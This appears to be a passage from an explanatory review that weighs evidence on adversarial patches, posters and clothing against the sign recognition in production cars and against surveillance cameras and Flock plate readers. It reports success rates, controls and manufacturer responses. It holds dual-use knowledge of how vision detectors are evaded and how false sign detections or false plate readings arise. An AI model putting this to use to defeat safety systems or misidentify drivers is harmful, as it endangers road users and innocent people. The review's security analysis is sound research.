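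The tape is weaker evidence about adversarial patches than it looks, because no optimiser designed it and it worked by making one printed digit look more like another. The first set of stickers is better evidence of transfer, but since a strip of tape was enough to mislead the camera, the stickers may also have worked just by making the digit look like a different one. The car accelerated only if it had the first version of a particular cruise-control feature and the driver switched it on in a certain way. The attack failed when McAfee later tried it on a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera, though McAfee calls that testing very limited.

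Jia and colleagues had the least data. The car they tested reads only speed limits and displays them after it has passed the sign. It displayed 40 km/h for the ordinary sign, but not for a sign designed to be undetectable or one designed to look like a different sign. Jia and colleagues confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once. By the calculation above, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and the car could also have missed a sign once for an ordinary reason such as glare.

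FTE is also the clearest example of a success that did not generalise. It worked on Jia and colleagues' car but failed on all four of Wang and colleagues' cars. The comparison is imperfect, because the later study used a rebuilt version of the method, American signs and different training data. Even so, the earlier result would have been no use to a buyer of one of those four cars. McAfee's failure with the newer camera suggests that an attack that works on one product may fail even on the same supplier's next one. In Wang and colleagues' study, success on one sign did not carry over to another sign on Car 2.

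Selective reporting probably makes production cars look more vulnerable in early studies than they were, because a team whose patches fail on a single car has little to publish. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a set of attacks and cars and reporting the results for every combination.

### A newer attack that makes false signs appear

The strongest result against production cars comes from an appearing attack called DiffSign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to design posters that resemble street art or advertising but are meant to make a car detect a road sign. Like the older attacks, DiffSign relies on a public surrogate model. Some of the researchers had also worked on the study of four cars.

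Ma and colleagues tested it on two unnamed production cars from leading brands. One poster looked like a 5 km/h speed limit sign to the car's camera, and another looked like a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers placed the posters directly ahead of the car or to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario while a passenger watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away from the site to clear its earlier detections. The false sign appeared in 97% of the runs.

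Ten runs per scenario are better evidence than one or three. If a poster succeeded in all ten, its true success rate under the same conditions would probably be at least 74%. Chance is also unlikely to explain this kind of success, because a car is unlikely to report a 5 km/h limit where there is none, though it can miss a real sign for many reasons.

The success rates of 6.67% and 97%, reported a year apart, are hard to compare because the attacks had different goals. An appearing attack is easier on a car that keeps detected signs in memory, because a single detection during the approach can be enough. The method also improved, at least on public models. In digital tests with stop signs, DiffSign averaged 82.7% across eight detectors, while the appearing version of SIB averaged 17%, despite scoring nearly 99% on its own surrogate. Ma and colleagues did not try SIB or any other older attack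 on the two cars, so their results don't show how much of the increase came from the better method and how much from the easier goal. They also did not test whether DiffSign can hide a sign.

The posters may have succeeded partly because they resemble the signs. When the researchers showed images to 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, so the pattern evidently keeps some of the sign's features. A plain poster with similar shapes and colours would have been a useful control in the car tests, but Ma and colleagues do not report one.

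Their test covered only two sign readers and two kinds of sign on one sunny afternoon, and the researchers say they do not understand why the method transfers so well. They counted an attack as successful if a false sign appeared on a display, and they do not report that either car slowed down. They examined the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. A false speed limit on a dashboard is mainly a nuisance to an attentive driver. It would be more dangerous in a car that adjusts its speed automatically, as the Teslas in the McAfee test did.

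### How manufacturers responded

Manufacturers have made few public responses, most of them about the McAfee test. McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019, several months before it published. Both companies thanked the researchers but announced no plans to fix the existing system, and Mobileye said that its newer cameras dealt with the problem. McAfee describes the work in its report as highly academic for now.

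In a fuller defence to the press, Mobileye said that the altered sign could also fool a human driver, and that the camera was meant to assist a driver, who remains responsible (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). The first point is fair for the strip of tape but would not apply to a poster that most people do not take for a sign. Mobileye added that autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone and would check signs against other data, such as maps. Tesla did not reply to Beene.

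A map would help against both kinds of attack, because it could supply a hidden speed limit or contradict a false one. There is little evidence that ordinary cars use this protection. Wang and colleagues read the websites and manuals of the 13 brands with sign recognition and found that only one brand mentioned any source besides the camera. However, carmakers may use map data without mentioning it in these materials.

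Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results and agreed to keep the models anonymous. Ma and colleagues also concealed the brands they tested, citing responsible disclosure. Concealing the cars' identities protects drivers while a weakness remains unfixed, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests on the same models and owners of Car 2 from finding out whether its maker has corrected the stop-sign function.

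## Why does a fooled frame often fail to fool the whole car?

The patches that Wang and colleagues tested against production cars hid a stop sign from six public detectors in 39% of frames, but fooled the cars in under 7% of runs. The patches did worse on the cars partly because the cars use different models, and the steps after detection may also have contributed. A sign reader combines detections from many frames, may keep the sign in memory, and then shows it on the dashboard. A self-driving car also tracks objects, plans a path and brakes, often using other sensors and a map. Each of these steps can cancel an error in a single frame, and some can make it last longer.

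### Detection: some frames matter more than others

Attack papers usually report success averaged over all frames of an approach, but a car only needs to detect a stop sign in time to brake. For their 2023 simulation study, Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed them in nine distance ranges. Of the existing attacks they tested, RP2 against the YOLOv2 detector had the highest average success rate and gave these results.

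| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Patched sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 42% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 10–15 m | 29% | 24% |
| 15–20 m | 69% | 65% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 100% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine ranges | 66% | 71% |

Most of the 71% in the last row comes from distances at which YOLOv2 could not detect an ordinary sign either, and the figure would have been 66% without a patch. The patch made a clear difference only in the last ten metres, which is too late for a car at normal speed.

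Whether a patch that hides a stop sign makes a car run it can depend on how hard the car brakes. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 35 mph, that is about 20 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). The FTE patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 96% of frames from 30 to 35 metres away, but almost never from 5 to 20 metres. In the simulator, the car stopped correctly in every run with hard braking. With gentle braking, the same patch made it run the stop sign in up to half of the runs, depending on the tracker settings.

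The redesigned attacks in the same study targeted the distances at which the car still has time to stop. The redesigned FTE patch made the simulated car run the sign in every trial at 35 mph, in 80% at 30 mph and in 10% at 25 mph. The researchers had white-box access to the detector, which they list as a limitation.

### Tracking: brief errors disappear, or last longer

A tracker usually ignores an object until the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and keeps a known object for a while after the detector loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one that developed FTE) describes a typical setting for a camera that takes 30 frames a second, in which the tracker accepts an object after 6 frames and drops it after 60 frames without a detection. Hiding a sign that the car is already tracking would then take two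 seconds of uninterrupted misses. The paper estimates that an attack would need a success rate of over 98% per frame, which no attack had achieved at the time. Even at 98%, if each frame were an independent trial, the attack would fool all 60 frames in a given run only about 30% of the time (0.98<sup>60</sup>).

This requirement depends heavily on the tracker. With the settings that Wang and colleagues took from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, a tracker drops an object after only 6 missed frames, and with those from Autoware, another driving system, it drops the object after 5. A much shorter gap in detection is therefore enough against these trackers.

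Trackers also have a weakness, because they estimate an object's motion from the positions of its boxes. An attack that briefly shifts a box slightly can make the tracker register a parked car as pulling out, or the car ahead as leaving the lane. In digital tests on 20 driving clips, Jia and colleagues found in 2019 that attacking two or three consecutive frames was enough on average. Attacks on three frames succeeded almost every time, while attacks that only tried to hide the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. The detector may recover immediately, but the false track can last up to two seconds.

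*ControlLoc* (2024) applied this idea to printed patches. It reports an average success rate of 77.5% against the perception software in tests with real vehicles. In simulation, the attack caused collisions and needless emergency stops at an average rate of 81.3%. Neither result shows that a printed patch has made a real car crash, but they do show that tracking is not a dependable defence against an attacker who plans for it.

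### Memory: why hiding is harder than appearing

Many production cars keep a detected sign in memory for much longer than two seconds. Wang and colleagues showed their four cars a sign for one to three seconds, then hid it for up to 60 seconds. Three of the cars still had it in memory. The researchers call this design spatial memorization because the car keeps a detected sign until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. This is sensible because a lorry may block the driver's view of the sign, and the sign leaves the camera's view shortly before the car reaches it.

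Spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, and Wang and colleagues designed new system-level metrics to reflect this. Under these metrics, a hiding attack succeeds only if the car misses the sign at every opportunity before passing it, while an appearing attack succeeds if the car detects the false sign at least once.

A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the car has *n* separate moments at which it could detect a sign, and that the attack fools it at each moment with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

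$$P(\text{hiding succeeds}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{appearing succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table's second and third columns apply these formulas to ten moments. The last two columns drop the independence assumption in half of the approaches, as explained below.

| Success at each moment | Hiding, independent | Appearing, independent | Hiding, half correlated | Appearing, half correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
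| 30% | under 0.001% | 97% | 15% | 64% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 35% | nearly 100% | 62% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | nearly 100% | 95% | 99.5% |

If the moments are independent, a patch that works half the time will almost never hide a sign but will almost certainly make one appear. Even a 90% patch hides the sign on only about a third of approaches. The 97% in the first row happens to match the share of runs in which the DiffSign posters produced a false sign on two production cars, so a poster that fooled the detector at only three moments in ten could have given that result.

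In real video, the results of nearby frames are correlated. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same print in the same light from almost the same angle, so if the patch fools one, it will probably fool the other. In the extreme case, every moment has the same outcome as the first, and both kinds of attack succeed with probability *p*. The last two columns assume that all ten moments have the same outcome in half of the approaches and are independent in the other half. Correlation makes the hiding attack much more likely to succeed and the appearing attack less likely to, but the appearing attack is still easier.

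Cao and colleagues recorded a clear case of correlated misses when they attached a printed patch to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car. From 4 metres away until collision, a small detector called YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for more than two seconds, or over 60 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second. It had reliably detected the same person behind a blank sheet of paper. If each frame had an independent 90% chance of a miss, a run that long would occur about once in 550 attempts. How much these misses matter depends on the car's speed. A car that takes two seconds to cover 4 metres is moving at walking pace and could still stop if it detected the person, whereas a car at 30 mph could not stop within that distance.

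Few published tests measure this correlation. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that the large patch benchmarks score fixed photographs or separately transformed images, and cannot follow one patch as the camera moves through a scene. A success rate from such a benchmark gives *p* but not the correlation, and both are needed to calculate the chance of fooling the car over a whole approach.

The patch's success rate also changes with distance, which makes the sign even harder to hide. If each moment is independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach is the product of the chances at each distance. One stretch of road where the detector reliably sees the sign brings that product close to zero, however well the patch works elsewhere.

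When Wang and colleagues re-scored earlier attacks with their system-level metrics, the scores of some hiding attacks fell to 6.6% or less. These attacks had white-box access to the detector, so they lost nothing in transfer, and the low scores come from the memory rule alone. According to the project's summary, the usual frame-based score can differ from the system-level score by about 50 percentage points, and the scores of hiding and appearing attacks can differ by more than 93 points. Wang and colleagues calculated how a car with memory would respond, without testing each attack on a car.

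### Memory cannot explain all the failures

Spatial memorization is probably not the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six patches that the researchers tried on it, in all 18 runs. Car 2, the only car that any patch fooled, had spatial memorization.

We can learn little from the three cars with memory about how well their detectors resist patches. If these detectors had been as easy to fool as the public ones, with the sign hidden in 39% of frames, a patch would have hidden the sign at all ten independent moments on only about one approach in 12,000. Memory would have concealed even a serious weakness in the detector, so a car that displayed the right sign may have missed it in most frames.

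The fourth car had no memory to rely on, so its detector probably kept finding the sign at close range despite the patches, most likely because they transferred badly to its model. On Car 2, two patches must have kept the stop sign undetected throughout three slow approaches each. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. If the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign on each approach, even that rate would require the patch to have about a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. Correlation between frames would lower the 90% figure, but Car 2's stop-sign detector was probably still much easier to fool with these patches than the typical public model.

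Differences in training could account for much of the variation between cars. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested a stop-sign image, supplied by SIB's developers, that was made to fool Faster R-CNN. It fooled another pretrained version of the same architecture in only 5% of cases, and the researchers suggest this was because the pretrained weights were different. Carmakers presumably train on their own road footage, which would include dirty, faded and partly covered signs, and this could make their models differ even more from any public surrogate.

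Camera processing may also be a cause. The camera's lens, resolution and automatic exposure, or software that compresses or sharpens the image before detection, could degrade the fine detail of a patch optimised on ordinary photographs. Nobody has measured this effect on the four cars, and it cannot easily explain why, on Car 2, the same patch methods hid the stop sign but not the 25 mph sign. If the car uses the same camera to read both signs, the difference must come from the detector, the type of sign or the individual patches. The detector's output for each frame would help separate these causes. A manufacturer can record that output, but outside researchers see only what the dashboard displays.

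### From a false detection to a crash or a needless stop

Attacks on signs may be unusually easy to defend against. Wang and colleagues also simulated a car approaching a pedestrian in a T-shirt with a published adversarial pattern, which earlier researchers had designed without considering how a car tracks objects and brakes. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged across three detectors and three speeds. The rate ranged from 0% for two of the detectors at 25 mph to 100% for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. The stop-sign patches had failed completely in the same study's main test, so the T-shirt result shows that weak attacks on individual frames can sometimes still affect braking. Wang and colleagues expect that checking the camera against another sensor, such as a laser scanner, would make these crashes harder to cause.

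Appearing attacks can also fail after detection. The favourable formula above applies to a car that needs one detection to display a sign, but a planner may need more evidence before it stops the car. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a patch disguised as a red flower on a pedestrian's T-shirt. The open-source driving agent, Simlingo, describes the scene in words before it acts, so the researchers could count how often it reported a stop sign.

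When one stationary pedestrian wore the patch on a shirt, the agent reported a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 times when the shirt was plain. The patch never brought the car to a full stop in ten runs. Two stationary pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern also had no effect on the driving. When the two walked alongside the car, which kept them in view for longer, the car stopped in 5 of 10 runs. The researchers conclude that an error has to persist to affect the driving.

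The controls make the patch's role less certain. An ordinary picture of the flower, without the adversarial pattern, stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and plain shirts did so in 1 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain these differences. The choice of agent also matters, because only Simlingo, of the 27 driving agents available to the researchers, reliably stopped for stop signs and drove on when there were none. If a simulated car ignores a fake sign, it may be because its agent ignores real ones too.

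Some newer driving systems leave out the separate tracker and use one network to turn camera images into a planned path. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a universal patch against four planners led to an average collision rate of 13.6%, compared with 38.4% for an attack that could alter the whole image and adapt to each frame. With the patch, the share of cases in which one planner, DiffusionDrive, brought the car dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

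An attacker can also try to prolong the error by changing the patch. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead of the victim displays patches and updates them as both cars move, steering the victim towards a destination the attacker chooses. This worked on two research agents in simulation and on a small model car. It needs a screen, live tracking and a second vehicle, so it takes much more work than leaving a printed patch by the road.

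### Other sensors, maps and the driver

A second sensor can correct a camera error only if it measures the same thing. Radar and laser scanners can detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, but radar cannot read a speed limit sign. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combined sensors. They do not consider such systems immune, since other researchers have built objects that both a camera and a laser scanner fail to detect. Whether the car is fooled also depends on which sensor the software prioritises when readings conflict.

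*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well braking systems and drivers prevent accidents after an attack. The researchers simulated a car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on a highway behind other traffic. To represent a successful attack, they fed openpilot errors of the size that earlier patches had caused, rather than using actual patches. The errors affected the distance to the car ahead, the steering, or both. Without protection, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented on its own.

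| Error | Driver | Automatic braking, same corrupted data | Automatic braking, independent sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 40% | 19% | 100% |
| Steering | 48% | 40% | 41% |
| Both | 69% | 26% | 42% |

Automatic braking prevented all the accidents caused by distance errors when it had its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth when it relied on the data the attack had corrupted. Knowing that a car has automatic emergency braking is therefore little reassurance without knowing where the system gets its data. Steering errors were harder to correct because braking does not bring a car back into its lane.

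Protections can also interfere with one another. When both kinds of error occurred together, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding automatic braking with an independent sensor lowered this to 52%. In the simulation, the braking system overrode the driver, who might otherwise have steered out of danger. The attack may not have caused every accident in these runs, since openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any injected error, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

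The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car at 50 mph travels 56 metres. The driver prevented 78% of the accidents from steering errors when the reaction time was one second, but only 40% when it was 3.5 seconds. Real drivers may do worse than the model if they have come to trust the system and stopped watching the road, or better if they notice the danger before any warning sounds.

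The driver is a stronger safeguard when the car only shows detected signs on the dashboard, because a person can usually still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it. A sign missing from the display matters mainly if the driver has also missed the real sign.

Maps are the most direct check on signs. Zhang and colleagues judge that an attack on a sign can make a self-driving car break a traffic rule only in certain situations and only if the car has no map data. Even a good map may omit temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, so a car that always trusted its map over its camera would ignore them. If it always trusted the camera instead, the map would give it no protection.

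## Do adversarial patterns work on surveillance cameras in service?

Many surveillance cameras now come with software that finds people, faces, vehicles or number plates in the footage, so the operator can receive alerts and search the recordings. Most patterns aimed at these cameras are hiding attacks, and many of their designers want privacy from automated tracking.

Tests of adversarial patterns differ greatly in realism, though news reports often describe any successful test as beating surveillance cameras. The table sorts the main claims by the most realistic test reported for each.

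| What was tested | What this kind of test covers | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| A public detector on a computer | Whether the pattern works when added to images digitally | Max Harari's number-plate frame; clothing patterns from the noRecognition project |
| A public detector behind a real camera | Also printing, folds, light and distance | The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues; a heat-activated T-shirt; Simon Weckert's shirt; a printed plate surround |
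| The deployed product | Also the manufacturer's own model, thresholds and image processing | noRecognition's car wrap, on a Flock plate reader; shop-bought clothing, on a home security camera |

Even a test on the product can differ from conditions in service, because the operator chooses where the camera points and how sensitive it is.

### Shirts and patches against public detectors

The best-known early work is *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) by Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé. YOLOv2, a public detector rather than a surveillance product, failed to detect a person who held their printed patch in front of the body. According to i-HLS's *Now You Can Bypass Camera Surveillance*, Van Ranst said that adapting the patch to off-the-shelf surveillance systems shouldn't be too hard, but that the team still needed to know which detector was in use. Outsiders seldom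 know which detector a closed camera uses.

The 2019 design is much less effective against other detectors. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), Long, Jiang and colleagues tested it digitally on four of them. It hid 25% to 35% of the people the detectors had found in the unaltered photographs, while their own pattern hid 38% to 54%. They printed their pattern on a T-shirt that looks plain black until a heating layer reveals it.

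Long and colleagues then filmed people wearing the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street, and report a success rate above 80%. However, they used their own camera and ran the footage through public detectors that they had retrained on pedestrian images. The test shows that the pattern can still work when printed on a shirt and worn by someone moving through a crowd, but not that the mall's own cameras would have missed the wearer. The effect on ordinary colour video also faded beyond 30 metres, and the shirt worked only within a viewing angle of 35°, while people pass real cameras at many angles, often steeper ones.

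Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed his shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. He altered a random pattern step by step until YOLO no longer reported a person. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a camera that ran YOLO. The box labelled "person" vanished whenever he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. Koebler does not mention repeating this with an ordinary shirt, which would also have covered much of his body. Cao and colleagues controlled for this in their pedestrian test by using a blank sheet of paper.

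The police have not disclosed which software the cameras at Kottbusser Tor run, so Weckert claims only that the shirt works on YOLO, which he chose because many cameras use some version of it. He plans to release a new pattern with each new version of YOLO. If a pattern needs replacing whenever YOLO is updated, its success on one version is weak evidence that it would work on an undisclosed system.

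### What do 31 million tests show?

The largest of these projects is noRecognition, run by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City. He trained a model to generate patterns and improve them whenever a detector still recognised the person or object underneath. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he had run about 31 million tests by August and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he had tried. Much of the work was still simulation when Wilmore interviewed him two months earlier for *No Recognition* (2026).

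The figure of 31 million measures the extent of Swearingen's search, not how often a pattern works. Among millions of patterns, some will do well on particular images by luck, so the best ones need a fresh test on images that weren't used in the search. The project runs such tests, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog summary of its research page. It scores each pattern on people who were not in the design images and compares it with a plain black garment that covers the same area. Few of the other demonstrations had as good a control.

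The most informative result in that summary is for a person detector reportedly taken from the firmware of commercial cameras. Patterns that covered the whole garment hid the person in 148 of 240 digital trials, or 62%. The detector still found the person in the rest, even though printing, creases or bad light had not weakened the pattern. The same patterns might do worse on a moving person in front of a real camera, where one detection in a few seconds of video could be enough to trigger an alert.

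The claim about 11 algorithms does not mean that one pattern beats all 11. Swearingen said in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", and that he was still searching for one pattern that works on many models. Eleven patterns that each beat a different known detector are little use to a buyer who walks past an unknown camera, because the buyer would have to guess which one to wear. If a single pattern beat all 11, that would be better evidence that it would work on a twelfth, although the twelfth could still differ from the rest.

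Reports also disagree about how closely the 11 algorithms resemble commercial products. The blog summary lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, and describes none of them as a vehicle detector or a plate reader. TechSpot writes that they include software used in systems "associated with" Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. A week later, *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) called some of them the software behind those products. These descriptions might be consistent if the products use models from the same public families, but a product's maker may have retrained such a model heavily. In that case, a pattern that beats the public version would still have to be tested on the product.

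### The wrapped car and the Flock camera

Flock Safety sells automatic plate readers to police forces and communities in the United States. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen gave noRecognition its first public test on one of them. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told the news site TechCrunch, though he said the wheels had been difficult. According to Cluley, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) called the demonstration encouraging but "still a single test", and noted that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

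The result looked weaker in the video. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows as well.

The body wrap alone did not hide the car from the product, even though its pattern came from a search of about 31 million tests. The result improved only when the team changed the car in a way that few drivers could copy, since a driver needs to see out of the windows. Wang and colleagues similarly found that patches that had worked on public models mostly failed on production cars.

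It is also unclear how much of the final success came from the adversarial pattern. Covering the windows hides some of a car's most recognisable features, so a plain wrap over the same area might also have lowered the camera's confidence, but Carscoops reports no such test. A fair comparison would test the same car unwrapped, covered in an ordinary busy design, and covered in the adversarial one.

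None of these accounts gives the number of passes, the speed or the distance. If the fully covered car drove past only once, the result is as weak as those from the single runs with production cars. Neither Carscoops article includes a response from Flock.

The team seems to have had access to the camera's confidence scores, which a driver on a public road would not. Carscoops reports the score for the unwrapped car but does not explain how the team obtained the readings. It also cites Swearingen as saying that the camera saves no photograph if its confidence is below 75%. Someone who can see the scores can tell that one design has failed and try another, as the team did when it covered the windows. The test is therefore good evidence that the camera can miss a car that a person would see easily, but weaker evidence that a pattern made at home would work on the first attempt.

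Despite these gaps, this is the only one of the 2026 demonstrations that used the commercial product it was meant to defeat. It shows that a Flock camera's detector can fail on a heavily disguised car. Repeating the test properly would take few resources.

### Frames and stickers for number plates

A plate reader has to find the plate in the image and then read the characters on it. A pattern on or around the plate can interfere with either step, and it is much less conspicuous than a wrapped car.

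Max Harari's project Scarecrow uses a photograph of a license plate to generate a patterned frame for that plate. Blaze Media reports that a plate detector's confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.00 in his tests, which the project describes as full evasion. Harari says he has not tried the frame on a Flock camera, though he expects it to work on different hardware and detectors.

The confidence score's fall to zero does not show how often the attack succeeds across different plates, distances and angles, or how a printed copy of the frame would perform. Harari also makes each frame for one plate, which is easier than making a universal patch.

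A physical test of a similar idea gave much weaker results. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, put a printed surround behind one car's license plate, leaving the plate visible. They designed the surround for fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose weights they had. They photographed the car from various distances and angles and in different light, and compared how often the plate was read correctly with and without the surround.

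| Test of the surround | Change in correct readings |
|---|---|
| Added digitally | −72.5% |
| Printed, all conditions together | −49.2% |
| Printed, full sunlight | −60.0% |
| Printed, at night with camera flash | +35% |

The attack lost about a third of its digital effect when printed and used outdoors, even though the researchers knew the target's weights. At night with a flash, the surround made the reader more accurate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the surround helped the detector find the plate, which was bright enough to read once located. A driver relying on the surround would not have known that it made the plate easier to read.

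The detector's average confidence fell by 23.4% in the digital tests and by 17.8% in the physical ones, far less than the fall to zero that Harari reported. This does not refute his figure, because the two projects used different designs and may have used very different detectors. But it does show why a digital score is not a reliable forecast of how a pattern will perform against a roadside camera. Kalidasu and Ganapathy photographed their patterns with a phone and a small drone, and they leave infrared cameras, which many plate readers use at night, to future work.

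They also made a second version of the surround to produce a particular false plate number, and it succeeded in 13.8% of the physical images. This may be more dangerous to other people than an unread plate, which just goes unrecorded, because a false reading could connect another driver with a place they never visited. Cluley notes that police have already stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after plate readers produced false matches.

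Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test their surround on commercial readers because they did not want to enable real harm. That choice is reasonable, but it means the most careful physical test of a plate pattern gives no direct evidence about products in use. They don't claim that their design would work on another reader, another car or even another plate.

The YouTuber Benn Jordan has made patterns that go on the license plate itself. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes a pattern meant to make software such as YOLOv8 or OpenALPR misread or miss a plate that people can still read. Carscoops describes a version on a clear sticker, and suggests that a driver who used both the sticker and Swearingen's wrap might escape the cameras altogether. It cites no test of the combination, or of the sticker on a Flock camera. The two patterns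 could also work less well together than separately, since each would change the image the other was designed for.

### Independent tests of commercial cameras

The designers ran most of these tests or supplied the patterns, and some sell their designs. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign for noRecognition clothing had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company wrote about it. Tests by people with nothing to sell are therefore especially useful.

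In one such test, some anti-surveillance clothing hid its wearer from a home security camera. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist set up a camera made by Imou, a popular brand in Europe, to notify her when it detected a person. She walked past it in ordinary clothes, then in products from several makers. The camera did not detect her in any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing or any of the four products from Yelo Pomelo. Unlike Weckert's demonstration, this test used the product's own software, and nothing in the review suggests that the makers had designed their clothes for that camera.

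The review is short and does not give the number of walks. It is also hard to tell whether the patterns caused the misses. A bulky or brightly printed garment with no adversarial pattern would have been a useful control. A missing notification is also only an indirect sign of a missed detection, since a camera that limits how often it sends alerts would skip some too. Someone could settle this in an afternoon by alternating ordinary and patterned clothes over a few dozen walks.

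The same review shows that success against one kind of recognition is weak evidence of success against another. The journalist wore the garments in front of a different program, which estimates the positions of a person's limbs, and they did not fool it. This may matter for cameras like those at Kottbusser Tor, which Weckert says can detect someone lying on the ground. If such a camera recognises posture with a separate model, a shirt that removes the "person" box from YOLO may leave that function working. In the review, infrared-blocking glasses also defeated an iPhone's face recognition but not the Imou camera's person alert.

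Independent testers have had particular trouble obtaining Flock's products. IPVM, which tests and reports on security equipment, said in 2024 that it had repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock's devices over the previous two years and that the company had blocked every purchase. IPVM had already tested plate readers from Motorola, Axis, Genetec and other competitors. These tests measure how accurately the devices read ordinary cars in different light and weather and at different speeds and angles. A test of adversarial patterns needs the same baseline to measure how many misses a pattern adds.

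Flock replied that controlled testing at one point in time does not reflect the changing conditions in which its customers use the system. It also said that the plate reader is only one part of its product, which is a network of devices and software. IPVM answered that it tests outdoors in realistic conditions and that Flock did not respond when asked whether it would allow a test alongside a police agency or community. Flock's argument about controlled tests has some merit, but it applies equally to a favourable test and to a successful attack. For example, a single drive past one camera in Las Vegas does not reflect conditions across a whole network.

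Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies cannot train their models on them. This may keep the patterns working for longer, but it also prevents other researchers from checking them. The day before the Def Con test, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that such clothing is probably "mostly security theater". His reasons are that nobody has tested it seriously and that a software update could remove any protection a test had found. The first reason may be a little too strong, because the Mozilla result suggests that some garments affect at least one real product. The second is harder to answer, because a camera's software, like an online service, can change without notice.

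### What does a missed detection achieve?

Swearingen told Wilmore that someone wearing a pattern that works against the software is "still on video", but that the system no longer logs that a particular person walked by at a particular time. A guard watching the screen will still see the wearer, and an investigator can find them later by going through the recording.

The protection still matters if the wearer is worried about mass tracking. Software can index everyone at a protest with almost no labor, while a human reviewer would need hours for each camera. A missed detection keeps the wearer out of that index and any automatic alerts. It helps much less after a serious crime, when the police know the place and time and have a reason to watch the footage.

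Plate readers may work differently from cameras that record continuously. If Swearingen is right that the Flock camera saves no photograph when its confidence is too low, a car that stays below the threshold may leave no image for anyone to review. That would be a much larger gain than hiding from a video system's search function. But Cluley and Carscoops' first article both say that the camera recorded the wrapped car, so it is unclear what the system kept after the drive.

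Hiding only the plate achieves less. Flock says its system can also identify a vehicle by its make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and decals, according to Carscoops. A July 2026 post on Schneier's blog is titled *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*. Users can also search for people by description. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), another post on that blog, quotes searches for a "person on skateboard" and for someone in an orange vest and a construction hat. A patterned shirt or car is very easy to describe, so if the detector notices it even once, the pattern can be used to identify the person or car it was meant to hide.

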